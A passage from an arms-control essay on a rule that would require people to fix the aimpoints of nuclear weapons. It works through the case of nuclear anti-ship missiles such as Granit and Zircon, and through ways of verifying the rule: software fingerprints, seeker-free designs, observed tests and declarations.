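The rule avoids the words "autonomous", "control" and "loop", which states define differently. It permits ballistic missiles, and it lets missiles navigate by star sightings or terrain matching and dodge interceptors. As far as outsiders can tell, American, British and French nuclear weapons already comply, and Chinese ones probably do, so these countries could adopt the rule now without changing their missiles.

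Nuclear anti-ship missiles are the hard case, because a ship takes its aimpoint with it.

| How the missile attacks a ship | Does the rule allow it? |
|---|---|
| Flies to coordinates that people entered before launch | Yes |
| Flies to coordinates that people update during flight | Yes |
| Checks the expected place, then detonates or cancels | Yes |
| Follows one ship that the crew locked on to before launch | No, unless the rule has an exception |
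| Searches an area and chooses a ship | No |

An exception for the fourth case would be reasonable. The rule could let a person fix either a point or one particular ship, provided the missile cancels its attack if it loses the lock. Without that condition, a missile that lost its target to a decoy could search again and find a tanker. The exception still carries a risk, because a crew can also lock on to the wrong echo.

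Without a seeker or updates, the missile has the same limit as Poseidon, because the crew must launch it from close enough that the ship can't leave the lethal area before it arrives. Suppose the warhead has SUBROC's lethal radius of 2.5 miles and the ship is travelling at 30 knots. The crew could then launch a Granit flying at 1,000 knots from about 83 miles away (2.5 × 1,000 ÷ 30), less than a quarter of its full range. They could launch a Zircon flying at six times the speed of sound from about 290 miles away, close to the 500 kilometres in the earlier example. Both figures assume that the crew knows the ship's exact position at launch, which is optimistic.

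Under the rule, Russia could keep a fast nuclear anti-ship missile largely unchanged, but it would have to use Granit at short range, send it updates, or aim it where the fleet was likely to be. Russian commanders would object that these limits make Granit less useful. Poseidon could still attack harbours, but it could hunt a carrier across an ocean only if people kept sending it new coordinates.

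Some dangers would remain. A missile sent to fixed coordinates destroys whatever is there, including a neutral ship that has just arrived, unless it has a sensor that can cancel the attack. A navy might also compensate for the lost seeker by using larger warheads or more of them. The rule would not prevent errors like the one in Belgrade, where people chose the aimpoint carefully but got the location wrong.

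### Checking a difference that lies in software

Arms control inspectors have mostly counted weapons. Under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, they could visit bases and check how many warheads a missile carried, but they had no right to read its targeting software. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026, and inspectors no longer make even these checks.

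Reading the software would be much harder to arrange. An enemy could use a seeker's code to build a decoy that fools it, so no navy would willingly hand the code over. Inspectors would also need to know that the code they had read was the code in the missile. A state could give them a digital fingerprint of the approved software, a short number that changes if anyone alters the program, and they could later check that a missile's software still matched it. A match would prove that nobody had changed the program, but not that the original was harmless. The owner could also load a different version after the inspectors had left.

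Hruby and Miller thought a ban on fully autonomous weapons would probably be easier to verify than a rule about recall, though they did not describe a method. The absence of hardware is the easiest thing to verify. If nuclear rounds had a solid metal nose instead of a radar seeker, inspectors could confirm it in minutes without seeing any code. SALT II, a treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979 but never ratified, set a precedent by relying on visible differences in an aircraft's design to show whether it could perform a particular mission, such as carrying long-range cruise missiles.

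The drawback is that a missile with no seeker also can't check its target and cancel. In the earlier example, checking the target before attacking or cancelling reduced the chance of hitting another ship from 10% to 0.2%. But a sensor that is only allowed to cancel an attack looks exactly like one that is allowed to choose the target. States would have to choose between the safer design and the one that others could verify.

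Tests can provide some evidence. A state could invite observers to watch it fire an unarmed missile at a ship that moves away after the launch. If the missile flew to the empty coordinates with other ships in view, the test would show that it can fly without choosing a new target, but not that it always does, because a crew might be able to switch it to another mode. Observers would learn more from a violation, since a missile that turned to follow the ship without receiving updates must be able to choose its target. Under New START, the United States and Russia exchanged flight data from a few missile tests each year, and a new agreement could extend this to anti-ship missiles.

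Declarations are the weakest evidence but the quickest to obtain. Each nuclear-armed state could list its nuclear weapons that carry a seeker and say what the seeker is allowed to do. The General Assembly has already urged these states to publish their policies on human control and to tell other governments how they apply those policies. A false declaration would be hard to expose in peacetime, but evidence from a wrecked missile, a defector or a budget document might contradict it years later. Engineers ordered to break the rule would also at least know that their government had promised to keep it.
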